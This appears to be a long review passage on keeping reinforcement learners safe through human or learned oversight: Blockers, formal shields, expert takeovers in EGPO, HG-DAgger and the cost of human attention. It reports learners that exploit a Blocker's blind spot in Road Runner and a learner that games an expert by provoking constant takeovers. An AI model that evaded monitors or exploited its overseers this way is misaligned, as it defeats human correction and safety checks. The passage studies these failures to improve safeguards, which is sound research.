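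*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had already found the same behaviour in simple test problems, where a standard deep Q-learning system kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it was learning. Its remedy is a "fear model" that predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps and lowers the learner's value estimates accordingly. The fear model trains on stored collections of safe and dangerous states, so the dangerous examples remain available after the learner stops visiting them, but somebody still has to supply those examples.

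With a Blocker in place, forgetting does much less harm. If the learner tries the forbidden action again, the Blocker stops it and the penalty retrains the learner to avoid it. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the learner keeps learning.

### How the learner got past the Blocker

The 0.0001 figure for Road Runner comes from a second attempt. In the first, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

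The cause was a quirk in the scoring. If Road Runner dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of the first level, where a learner can earn more points than on the harder second level. The Blocker had learned to stop the usual way of doing this, but the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until the Coyote, Road Runner's pursuer, caught it. The top of the screen looks different from the rest of the level, and Saunders and colleagues presume that this is why the Blocker failed to stop it.

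They then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained it. This cut the average death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate, another 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths, which would be unacceptable if a death meant a real injury.

The failure shows why a good test score is weak evidence that a Blocker is safe. Suppose a Blocker misjudges one dangerous situation in a thousand, an error rate of 0.1 per cent on a fixed test set. If the situation it misses also earns reward, the learner will come to seek it out, perhaps in every episode. This requires no intent to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that is rewarded and not blocked. In effect, training searches for the classifier's mistakes, and a fixed classifier is never updated to correct them.

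This weakness did not appear in Pong, probably because the catastrophe there was simple. The Blocker needed to recognise little more than the paddle's position, and 120 labelled catastrophes were enough. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling as the learner's behaviour changes. This would fix the gaps the human sees, but the learner may find others after the human has left.

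### What later Blockers changed

The 2017 experiments used learners that needed millions of frames, and a Blocker that judged one action at a time. Later researchers changed both.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, began training with a model-based learner, which plans ahead. A human blocked its unsafe actions for the first 1,000 steps, and the Blocker was trained on those decisions. In a game where the learner must cross an island without falling into the water, this Blocker caught every dangerous action in a held-out test, compared with 96 per cent for one trained on data from a model-free learner.

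During training, however, the planning learner still reached 22 catastrophic states with its Blocker. The model-free learner reached 157 with its Blocker and 188 without one. Its Blocker caught 96 per cent of dangerous actions in the test but prevented only about a sixth of the catastrophes during training. The most likely explanation, as in Road Runner, is that the learner went on to meet situations unlike those in the test.

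*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addressed catastrophes that a last-moment correction cannot prevent. One of its tasks is to steer a puck to a target without touching a barrier. The 2017 method handled the easy version, in which the puck can stop at once. It failed on the hard version, in which the puck needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed, so by the time a Blocker recognises an imminent collision, it is too late to brake.

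Their system uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead before it acts. A group of Blockers rates the predicted states, and if any looks too dangerous, a planner replaces the current action. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both versions of the puck task and reduced them in three harder tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged robot. Because the model could predict which earlier actions would lead to the obstacles, the human only had to label the obstacles themselves as unsafe, which took three to five hours per task. But the designers must still choose how far ahead the system looks, and if that is too short, it will intervene too late. The system also needs a good model, which it has to learn from experience.

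### Ending the episode

An emergency stop is cruder than a block because it ends the attempt and sends the learner back to the start. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, studied stops that trigger whenever the learner leaves a chosen set of states and give it no further reward. A supervisor can trigger the stop, or the system can infer the set from recordings of an expert. The recordings only need to show which states the expert visited, so video without a record of the controls may be enough.

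Their main interest is faster learning. Most tasks require only a small part of the environment, and a learner that is never allowed into the rest wastes no time exploring it. The price is that a stop may rule out a state that a good policy sometimes needs. If $J$ is the total reward over an episode of $T$ steps, with each step's reward between 0 and 1, then the best policy under the stops, $\hat{\pi}^*$, satisfies

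$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat{\pi}^*) \le T \sum_{s \notin \hat{S}} h(s).$$

Here $\hat{S}$ is the set of permitted states and $h(s)$ is the probability that the expert visits state $s$ at least once in an episode. If an episode has 100 steps and the visiting probabilities of the excluded states add up to 0.02, the best policy under the stops scores at most 2 points less than the expert out of a possible 100. If the expert never visits the excluded states, that policy scores at least as well as the expert. Excluding states could greatly reduce learning losses, because one term in the known limits on these losses grows with the square of the number of states, so halving that number cuts the term to a quarter.

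In a game about crossing a slippery frozen lake, stops on half of the states greatly sped up learning and barely affected final performance. Ten recorded runs by the expert were enough to choose the permitted states well. In a simulation of a running robot, stops improved final performance because they ruled out poor habits that many learners otherwise got stuck in, such as flipping the robot over and scooting along.

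An emergency stop works as a safety device only where stopping is safe. A robot arm can usually freeze in place, but a car on a motorway or a drone in mid-air can't, so an expert who substitutes a safe action is more useful there. The stop triggers after the learner has left the permitted set, so that set needs a margin around any real danger. Ainsworth and colleagues measured how fast and how well their systems learned, so their results do not show how many accidents such stops would prevent.

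### Shields built from a specification

A Blocker infers safety rules from examples. If designers can write the rules down, they can instead build a shield, which checks each action against a formal specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a specification in temporal logic (a language for stating what must always or never happen) and a simplified model of how the environment can respond.

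The construction treats safety as a game. The environment may make any move that the model allows, including the worst one. The algorithm computes the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the system can keep to the specification for ever, whatever the environment does. In a state $g$ with observation $l$, the shield permits the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state of the game. An action that looks harmless now is therefore forbidden if it could lead to a state with no safe way out.

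"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is up to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it if the tank holds more than 93 litres, although that number does not appear in the specification. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen.

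The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. When the shield replaces an action, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises updating value estimates from the action the system carried out, not only from the one the learner proposed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving simulation, the car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation without changing the learner's performance. Like the Blocker, the shield must stay on after training because the learner may still propose unsafe actions.

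The guarantee covers every state in the model, including those the learner has not yet reached. The kind of search that defeated the Road Runner Blocker therefore cannot find a dangerous action that the shield allows unless the model or the specification is wrong. Getting both right is difficult. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main drawback of their method but consider it unavoidable.

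For Atari games, the emulator that runs the game can serve as an exact model, which nobody has for a busy street. In 2021 Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available learners violated most of them. A shield that used the emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead made the learners safer.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build shields for environments with unknown dynamics. The method estimates from samples how likely each action is to lead to each state, puts an interval around each estimate and plans for the worst case within the intervals. With high confidence, this keeps the chance of a violation below a limit the designers choose. Shields that used only the best single estimate often exceeded that limit when data were scarce.

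This caution requires a lot of data. If 100 trials of an action never led to a particular bad state, a 95 per cent interval of the type they use still allows a probability of up to 3.6 per cent. After 20,000 trials without that outcome, the upper limit is about 0.02 per cent. With too few samples, the method sometimes could not construct a shield. The experiments drew their samples from a simulator, trying every action in every state. Doing that on a real robot would cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent, so the data would have to come from a simulator or from earlier records.

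Other researchers have tried to keep shields reliable when conditions change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adjusts the boundary between safe and unsafe states while the system runs, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. *SAFTER* (2026) filters a walking robot's commands by checking whether a backup manoeuvre could still recover from them within a limited time. It reports robust navigation among obstacles arranged differently from those in training, in simulation and on a real robot. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ready-made software for using shields in ordinary reinforcement learning projects remains scarce.

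Designers have good reason to prefer a shield to a learned Blocker when they can specify a danger and model what leads to it. A tank's water level is easy to specify, but a rule against frightening cyclists is much harder, even though a person in the passenger seat may recognise at once that the car is frightening one.

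## Taking over control and handing it back

Replacing a single action is often not enough to get a learner out of danger. A car drifting towards a barrier at speed may need several seconds of braking and steering, and if the learner regains control after a fraction of a second, it can undo the correction. In a takeover, the expert keeps driving, so the stored data contain the whole recovery.

Peng and colleagues built expert guided policy optimization (EGPO), a complete learning method based on takeovers. Unlike human intervention RL, EGPO needs an expert that can already do the whole task well.

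### When the expert takes over

In the main experiments the expert is a trained driving policy. The gate looks up the probability that this policy gives to the learner's proposal $a_L$ and compares it with a threshold $\eta$:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_L & \text{if } \pi_E(a_L|s) \ge \eta \\ a_E \sim \pi_E(\cdot|s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the car is closing on a slow lorry, and the expert would brake with probability 0.70, hold its speed with probability 0.27 and accelerate with probability 0.03. If $\eta$ is 0.05, the learner may brake or hold its speed. If it proposes accelerating, the expert acts instead, and the system records an intervention.

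The gate repeats this check at every step, so a takeover has no fixed length. The expert keeps driving while the learner proposes actions that the expert would hardly ever choose, and the learner regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable one. A program can switch back and forth like this several times a second, which a person could not do.

This gate measures disagreement with the expert, which is only a proxy for danger. If 30 steering angles on an open road are equally good and the expert chooses evenly among them, each has a probability of about 0.033, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects them all. The gate also accepts a dangerous action if the expert would choose it at least one time in twenty.

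A gate based on the expert's probabilities has the advantage that nobody has to write down what counts as dangerous. Peng and colleagues also tried a gate with hand-written rules, which intervened when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Learners trained with the hand-written rules reached their destination in 57 per cent of test drives, compared with 85 per cent for those trained with the expert's probabilities. The researchers attribute the difference to the difficulty of listing every dangerous situation.

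The value of $\eta$ determines how much the learner may explore. The expert never intervenes when $\eta$ is 0 and supplies all the data when it is 1. Among the values tested, performance fell as $\eta$ rose above 0.05.

### Learning from the reward and from the takeovers

EGPO trains the learner with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method in which one kind of neural network estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$ and another serves as the policy. Training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates, with a bonus for varied choices so that the learner keeps exploring.

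The task reward trains the value network in the usual way, from the executed actions. During a takeover, these are all the expert's. Suppose the value network assigns a value of 6 to accelerating into a junction and 5 to braking, and the expert brakes. The data then contain no outcome for accelerating, so nothing directly corrects the 6, and the policy continues to favour accelerating.

To deal with this, Peng and colleagues borrowed conservative Q-learning from offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner trains on a fixed set of recordings and cannot test its guesses. They add an extra loss for states in which the expert was in control:

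$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_L}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

The experiments used a weight $\beta$ of 3. If the learner would always accelerate and the expert would always brake, the extra loss at the junction is 3 × (6 − 5) = 3. Training reduces this extra loss by lowering the estimate for accelerating and raising the one for braking. The ordinary value loss still applies to all the data and pulls the estimates for executed actions back towards the rewards that followed.

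Removing the conservative loss lowered test success from 85 to 80 per cent. The standard deviations across repeated runs were 5 and 8 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that the loss improves the final policy. Peng and colleagues also report that training was less stable without it.

### Putting a price on interventions

Neither the task reward nor the conservative loss directly discourages the learner from needing the expert. EGPO therefore sets a limit $C$ on interventions:

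$$\max_{\pi_L}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le C,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the expert acts at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. In the experiments $C$ was 20, and an episode could last up to 1,500 steps. At the study's rate of roughly five steps a second, 20 interventions amount to about four seconds of expert driving.

A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, turns this limit into a penalty for each expected intervention. A separate network, $Q_C$, estimates how many interventions will follow an action, and training shifts the policy towards actions with a high value of $Q - \lambda Q_C$. An action that brings 3 more points of reward but two more interventions than another scores higher when $\lambda$ is 1 and lower when $\lambda$ is 2.

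The right penalty $\lambda$ for each intervention changes as the learner improves. The standard method raises $\lambda$ whenever interventions exceed the limit and lowers it whenever they fall below. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why this tends to overshoot. Suppose the limit is 20 interventions per episode and the learner averages 30. The penalty rises with every update until the average reaches 20, so it is highest at that point. The learner then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, and the penalty falls slowly. By the time it is low enough, interventions are climbing past 20 again. Control engineers call a rule that adds up past errors in this way integral control, and oscillation is a familiar problem with it.

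Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a PID controller, which combines three responses to the error (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). If $\delta_k$ is the average number of interventions per episode at update $k$ minus the limit, EGPO sets

$$\lambda = K_P\,\delta_k + K_I \sum_{i \le k} \delta_i + K_D\,(\delta_k - \delta_{k-1}),$$

and keeps $\lambda$ from going below zero. The proportional part responds to the present excess and disappears with it. The integral part remembers past excesses, so some pressure remains if the learner stays above the limit for a long time. The derivative part reduces the price when interventions are already falling and raises it when they are climbing.

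Peng and colleagues used $K_P = 5$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.1$. If the average has just fallen from 34 interventions to 30, the target is 20, and the excesses so far add up to 400, the penalty is 50 + 4 − 0.4 = 53.6. Once the average reaches 20, the first term is zero and the penalty is about 4. When they went back to the standard method of setting the penalty, training became highly unstable and the success rate fell to 67 per cent.

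### The limit on risk during training

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the car enters unsafe states during training. They assume that in every state the expert chooses an unsafe action with probability at most $\epsilon$. Let $\hat{V}$ be the expected number of steps that lead to an unsafe state, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\hat{V} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'\right).$$

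$K'$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate accepts in any state. Raising $\eta$ lowers $1/\eta$ and makes the gate stricter, which also reduces $K'$. The derivation in the appendix ends in the same formula. $\hat{V}$ is a discounted count of failures and can exceed 1, although Peng and colleagues call it a cumulative probability of failure.

Take an expert that errs once in a thousand steps, so $\epsilon$ is 0.001, with $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\eta$ = 0.05 and $K'$ = 1. Then

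$$\hat{V} \le 0.1 \times (1 + 20 + 99) = 12.$$

For comparison, the limit for the expert driving alone is 0.1, and a car that entered an unsafe state at every step would score 100. The theorem's limit for the learner and expert together is 120 times the limit for the expert alone, equivalent to a failure on 12 per cent of steps. If the expert errs once in a hundred steps, the formula gives a limit of 120, which is above the maximum score and so does not constrain the risk.

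The limit gets worse as the designers give more weight to the distant future. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* that it grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.999 and everything else stays the same, the formula gives 1,020, while the maximum is 1,000.

The proof adds up three sources of risk. In the example, the expert's own errors contribute 0.1. Unsafe actions that pass the gate contribute 2. The expert gives each accepted action a probability of at least $\eta$ but all unsafe actions together at most $\epsilon$, so the accepted unsafe actions have a total size of at most $\epsilon/\eta$, or 0.02. The remaining 9.9 covers the expert's possible errors in states that the learner's accepted actions lead to.

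Much of this looseness comes from the proof, not the gate. Suppose the car chooses from a finite list of actions. The expert gives the unsafe actions a total probability of at most 0.001, so none of them can reach the threshold of 0.05, and the gate rejects them all. Only the expert's own failures remain, and the limit drops from 12 to 0.1.

However, the theorem as proved does not cover continuous actions, such as the steering and acceleration in Peng and colleagues' own driving experiments. For continuous actions, $\pi_L(a|s)$ is a probability density, which can be greater than 1, but one step of the proof treats it as at most 1. A learner could choose only from the small set of unsafe actions that the gate accepts, and it would then fail at every step. The same weakness appeared in Road Runner, where training led the agent to the situation that the Blocker misclassified.

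The assumption about the expert is also stronger than it looks, because it applies to every state the learner might reach, including those a careful expert would never enter. It therefore excludes dead-ends. If a car is already sliding into a wall, for example, every available action ends in a crash, so even a perfect driver errs with probability 1.

Where its assumptions hold, the theorem gives a limit on training risk that is proportional to the expert's error rate. This limit applies from the first step of training, however badly the learner behaves. The theorem does not show that the learner and expert together are nearly as safe as the expert alone, and it gives no guarantee for the learner once the expert is gone.

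### Results in simulated traffic

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The car senses its own speed and heading, the route ahead, and 240 distances to objects within 50 metres. The learner controls steering, acceleration and braking. It trained on 100 scenes and then drove without the expert in 50 new ones. Each collision with a vehicle, cone or warning triangle added 1 to the safety cost.

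Each training run lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. The methods that learned from recordings used 250,000 steps of driving by the same expert. For DAgger, the expert and the learner shared the driving during data collection, and the learner drove a larger share over time.

| Driver | Test drives completed | Safety cost per test drive |
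|---|---|---|
| The expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Soft actor-critic with a limit on safety cost, no expert | 65% | 2.21 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

EGPO completed almost as many drives as its expert, with less than half the safety cost. Cloning had an even lower safety cost, but it averaged only 15 kilometres an hour against EGPO's 27.5 and failed to finish 43 per cent of its drives, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything.

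Unfinished drives do not explain the whole difference, though. The total cost divided by the number of completed drives is 0.66 for EGPO, 0.33 for offline reinforcement learning and 0.23 for cloning. The table is good evidence that EGPO learns to complete more drives than the methods trained on recordings, but poor evidence that it learns to avoid collisions better. EGPO's cost of 0.56 means more than one collision in every two drives, on average.

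EGPO's clearest safety advantage came during training. With the expert monitoring, the safety cost stayed close to zero and below the expert's own, while the learners without an expert had to collide to learn. The car also reached its destination about as often as the expert from the start of training, because the expert took over whenever the learner proposed an action the expert was unlikely to take.

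These figures leave out the collisions that happened while the expert was being trained. Peng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, with large amounts of data and extra penalties for dangerous actions. They do not report how many accidents this involved, but a later study by the same group gives a rough idea. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained learners in MetaDrive with the same basic algorithm and recorded about 11,600 safety violations in a million steps. EGPO shows how a learner can benefit from an existing safe expert. On a real road, designers would first need to get one, either by training it in a good simulator or by using a person.

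### What the learner does when interventions cost nothing

The most revealing experiment removed the limit on interventions. The expert took over extremely often during training, and when the learner was tested without the expert, it drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed no test drives.

This behaviour came from the training data. Whenever the car headed for the edge, the expert steered it back and continued the drive, and the reward for that good driving counted towards the learner's return. The value estimates were therefore high near the edge. The task reward did not distinguish the expert's progress from the learner's, so a policy that provoked constant takeovers could earn as much as one that drove well.

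The learner can behave this way just by repeating what earned reward during training. It needs no model of the expert, although Peng and colleagues describe the behavior as deceiving the expert. Li and colleagues found the same failure with a human expert, and their learner also completed no test drives when they removed the limit.

The opposite experiment kept the limit and set the task reward to zero throughout training. The learner still completed 79 per cent of its test drives, more than any of the imitation methods. In this simulator, it could learn most of the task from what the expert did and when the expert had to act. This is encouraging for tasks where nobody can write a good reward, but a learner trained without one depends more on the expert's judgement.

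### Weaker experts

To see how much the quality of the expert matters, Peng and colleagues replaced it with two earlier versions of the same policy. One completed 60 per cent of its test drives and the other 30 per cent. Learners with the weaker experts had higher safety costs during training and earned lower returns in tests. The researchers suspect that an immature policy intervenes erratically, which makes it hard to learn which actions were wrong.

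The rise in training cost fits the theorem, in which risk grows with the expert's error rate. But almost any account of supervision would predict that worse drivers are worse at keeping the agent safe, so the result is only weak evidence for the formula itself.

Xue and colleagues later tested EGPO with experts of high, medium and low ability. The medium and low experts limited how good the learner became. Interventions also remained frequent, because the gate gives the expert control whenever the two disagree, even if the learner's action is better.

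One example is a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner proposes to overtake, but a cautious expert would keep following, so the gate rejects the attempt. The car never overtakes, and the learner never finds out that overtaking would have earned a higher reward. A strict gate that protects the learner from its own mistakes therefore also keeps it from correcting the expert's.

Xue and colleagues propose a gate that compares expected returns instead. The expert takes over only if its own choice has a clearly higher estimated return than the learner's, or if the estimates are too uncertain to trust. Learners trained this way outperformed their weaker experts and had lower training costs than learners trained with EGPO. However, safety now depends on the value estimates. If the estimate for a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre is too high, this gate will allow it, while a gate based on the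 expert's usual actions would probably have stopped it.

### A small trial with a human expert

In a preliminary trial, a staff member took the expert's place and watched the learner drive on a single map. They pressed a paddle on the steering wheel to take over whenever they felt it was necessary, so their judgement replaced the probability threshold.

After 15,000 steps, the learner completed 90 per cent of its test drives without help. Soft actor-critic with a limit on safety cost and no human supervisor needed 185,000 steps to reach 94 per cent. A policy cloned from 15,000 steps of the same person's recorded demonstrations completed no drives, even though the person drove more for those recordings than in the EGPO run, where they controlled only a small part of the steps.

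The total safety cost during training was 6.14 with the human expert and 452.5 for the learner that trained alone, about 74 times higher. Most of that difference arose because training with the expert took fewer steps. Per step, the cost was about six times lower with the expert. It was not zero, so some collisions happened despite the supervision.

The trial used one supervisor and one map, so it cannot show how well the result would carry over to other people or roads. The learner that trained alone also had a lower safety cost in tests, at 0.06 per drive against 0.12 for the learner with a supervisor. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that human takeovers can speed up learning, but not that they lead to a safer driver after training.

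Peng and colleagues presented all these results at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2021, so the comparisons cover only methods available by then. Driving researchers have since moved to human experts. In 2022, Li and colleagues used a person as the expert and dropped the automatic gate and the task reward. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, and Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, also train simulated drivers from human takeovers. *From Learning to Mastery* describes such training in a real vehicle on campus roads, among pedestrians and cyclists.

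## When human supervisors step in, and what their attention costs

EGPO's automatic gate checks every action with the same speed and strictness, which no person can do. When a person decides when to intervene, the protection depends on measurable human factors, such as what prompts a takeover, how long it takes and how long the person's attention lasts.

### A gate held by the driver

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) addresses a problem with sharing control. Ordinary DAgger randomly chooses which steps the expert controls, so the car responds to the driver's steering only some of the time, which feels something like a lag in the controls. Kelly and colleagues argue that people then change how they steer, which makes their actions worse examples to learn from. Pilots who overcorrect an aircraft can cause oscillations in a similar way.

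HG-DAgger gives the driver uninterrupted control instead. The driver has some set of states $\mathcal{P}$ in mind that they consider safe. They take over when the car leaves it, steer back and return control by pressing a button. Only these recoveries enter the training data:

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, \pi_E(s_t)) : s_t \notin \mathcal{P}\},$$

where $o_t$ is what the learner observes in state $s_t$. After each round, the system retrains the policy on the original demonstrations and all the recoveries so far.

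Nobody writes $\mathcal{P}$ down, so the method estimates it from the takeovers. The learner is a group of neural networks trained on the same task, which tend to disagree where they have seen little data. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of their steering and speed commands, the learner's "doubt" is

$$d(o) = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2}.$$

The system logs the doubt at each takeover and sets a threshold at the mean of the last quarter of the log. After 40 takeovers, the threshold is the mean of the last 10 entries, which come from policies close to the finished one. The system treats states with doubt at or below the threshold as safe.

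A threshold learned this way depends on how quickly the driver reacts. If doubt rises as the car strays, a slow driver takes over at a higher level of doubt, and the threshold ends up too high. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the threshold by even a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe.

They tested the method on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. The policy's doubt was a useful sign of danger on this road. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states where its doubt was above the threshold as when it started below it, and it left the road 20 times as often. The researchers also drove a real car among simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision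 and left the road six times.

The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre would drive a kilometre without one about 37 per cent of the time, so the difference between one collision and none means little. Kelly and colleagues treat the road test only as a reason for further trials. They say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a human can't quickly recognise and respond to danger.

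### The price of labelling a danger

HG-DAgger needs a driver for as long as training lasts. Human intervention RL should need less human time, because the person watches only until the Blocker, the classifier that imitates their decisions, has enough examples. Saunders and colleagues worked out how long that takes. If the person spends $t_{\text{human}}$ seconds on each of $N_{\text{all}}$ observations, the total time is

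$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times N_{\text{all}}.$$

The Blocker needs a certain number of attempted catastrophes, $N_{\text{cat}}$, among those observations. If there are $\rho$ observations for every attempted catastrophe, then $N_{\text{all}} = \rho N_{\text{cat}}$, and

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds of human time, or about 4.4 hours.

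After 200,000 frames the learner had mostly stopped trying to enter the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. A designer might still want a Blocker for a learner that already avoids the zone, because the avoidance may not carry over fully to a new environment. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching around the clock (333 eight-hour shifts). Each example would take about 22 hours, compared with a little over two minutes for the fresh learner.

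As a learner gets safer, its expert intervenes less often and so must supervise for longer to label each remaining danger. Kelly and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their last round of training, which produced fewer labels than planned because the expert rarely had to rescue the car.

Faster labelling would not solve the problem. Saunders and colleagues put the human limit at about 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed the 120 examples would take 14 days of nonstop labelling. Learners that need less experience would reach distant parts of an environment sooner, but they would also learn sooner to avoid whatever the human blocks, which raises $\rho$. The researchers estimate that in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the ledges are spread over many rooms, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach them all, and a human would need at least a year to watch.

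One of their proposals is a learner that seeks out catastrophes early, while the human is still there to block them. This lowers $\rho$, but it relies on the human to stop every attempt. If a supervisor independently catches each attempt with probability 0.99, the chance of missing at least one in 120 is $1 - 0.99^{120}$, or about 70 per cent. On a real road, a single miss could be catastrophic, and the formula leaves out this risk because it covers only labelling time.

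### What prompts people to intervene

Saunders and Sastry knew exactly which events they were guarding against, but people who supervise robots usually have less specific instructions. Researchers have often simulated such supervisors as reacting to each bad action. The *Q-OIL* study compared this assumption with the behaviour of eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated robot arm learning three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, some 40,000 of them under human control.

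To judge the timing of the takeovers, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function $V^*$, which rises as the arm gets closer to success. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. The difference lay in the preceding steps, over which the value had flattened or fallen. The researchers turned this into a model of the human gate, which measures recent progress as

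$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}),$$

where $k$ is the number of steps over which the supervisor judges the robot. If $\Delta_t$ falls short of $\delta$, the least progress the supervisor accepts, they take over with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise they take over with a lower probability, $\beta$. If $k$ is 20 and $\delta$ is 0.02, for example, a rise in value from 0.40 to 0.41 over 20 steps makes a takeover likely, while a rise to 0.50 does not.

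On human data held back for testing, the model predicted 61 per cent of the takeovers, but only 17.5 per cent of its predicted takeovers happened. A model based on the quality of single actions did worse, at 45 and 11 per cent. Neither model can reliably predict when a particular person will step in.

The progress model did better as a stand-in for people when comparing learning methods. Four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0). Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that the success rates themselves were similar.

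The corrections were often poor. On average, a person's action during a correction left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times in recorded demonstrations. In about 30 per cent of the interventions, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over. One likely reason is that supervisors have to start from an awkward position they did not choose.

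Participants in this study stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the main finding partly reflects their instructions. The finding does fit the experience of Liu et al., who list four situations in which a robot arm learning to handle objects needs human help: it oscillates around one spot, moves away from its target because of faulty value estimates, meets an obstacle or gets stuck. Most of these are failures to make progress, and only the obstacle poses an obvious risk of collision.

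The *Q-OIL* tasks used a simulated tabletop, where a stalled arm harms nobody and the supervisor has time to think. The gate model would work badly for imminent danger because $V^*$ assumes the best possible actions from the present state onwards. A car speeding towards a barrier may be making excellent progress, and its value stays high as long as perfect braking could still save it. The value drops sharply only once the crash is unavoidable, so a supervisor who followed this gate would take over too late. Real people presumably also react to visible danger, but the study can't show how early.

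### Waiting to see whether the learner recovers

In the driving simulations of *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, the human experts sometimes did not react in time. At other times, they saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see if it would correct itself. Some took over too late to prevent a crash.

The paper models a supervisor who adds up the learner's recent errors and intervenes when the total exceeds a tolerance. One critical error can exceed the tolerance immediately, while small errors have to accumulate. If the learner makes an error of size 1 at every step, a supervisor with a tolerance of 5 intervenes at the sixth step and one with a tolerance of 15 at the sixteenth. At ten steps a second, the more tolerant supervisor intervenes one second later. The researchers expect tolerance to grow as the learner improves, because people begin to trust it to fix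 its own mistakes.

Late interventions are also worse training data, because they show the learner how to escape a crash but not how to stay on course. The researchers trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of corrections made after short, medium and long delays. The task was to control a simulated humanoid, which is too difficult for people, so a trained policy served as the expert. After training, the failure rate was about three times as high with long delays as with short ones.

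### Reaction time on the road

The most extensive measurements of human takeovers come from research on partly automated cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) define takeover time as the time between the car's request for help and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It averaged 1.14 seconds over 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, and 2.72 seconds over 520 cases in published studies. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

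At 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour, a car travels 25 metres for every second of delay. If the driver takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes with a steady deceleration $a$, a car travelling at speed $v$ stops after
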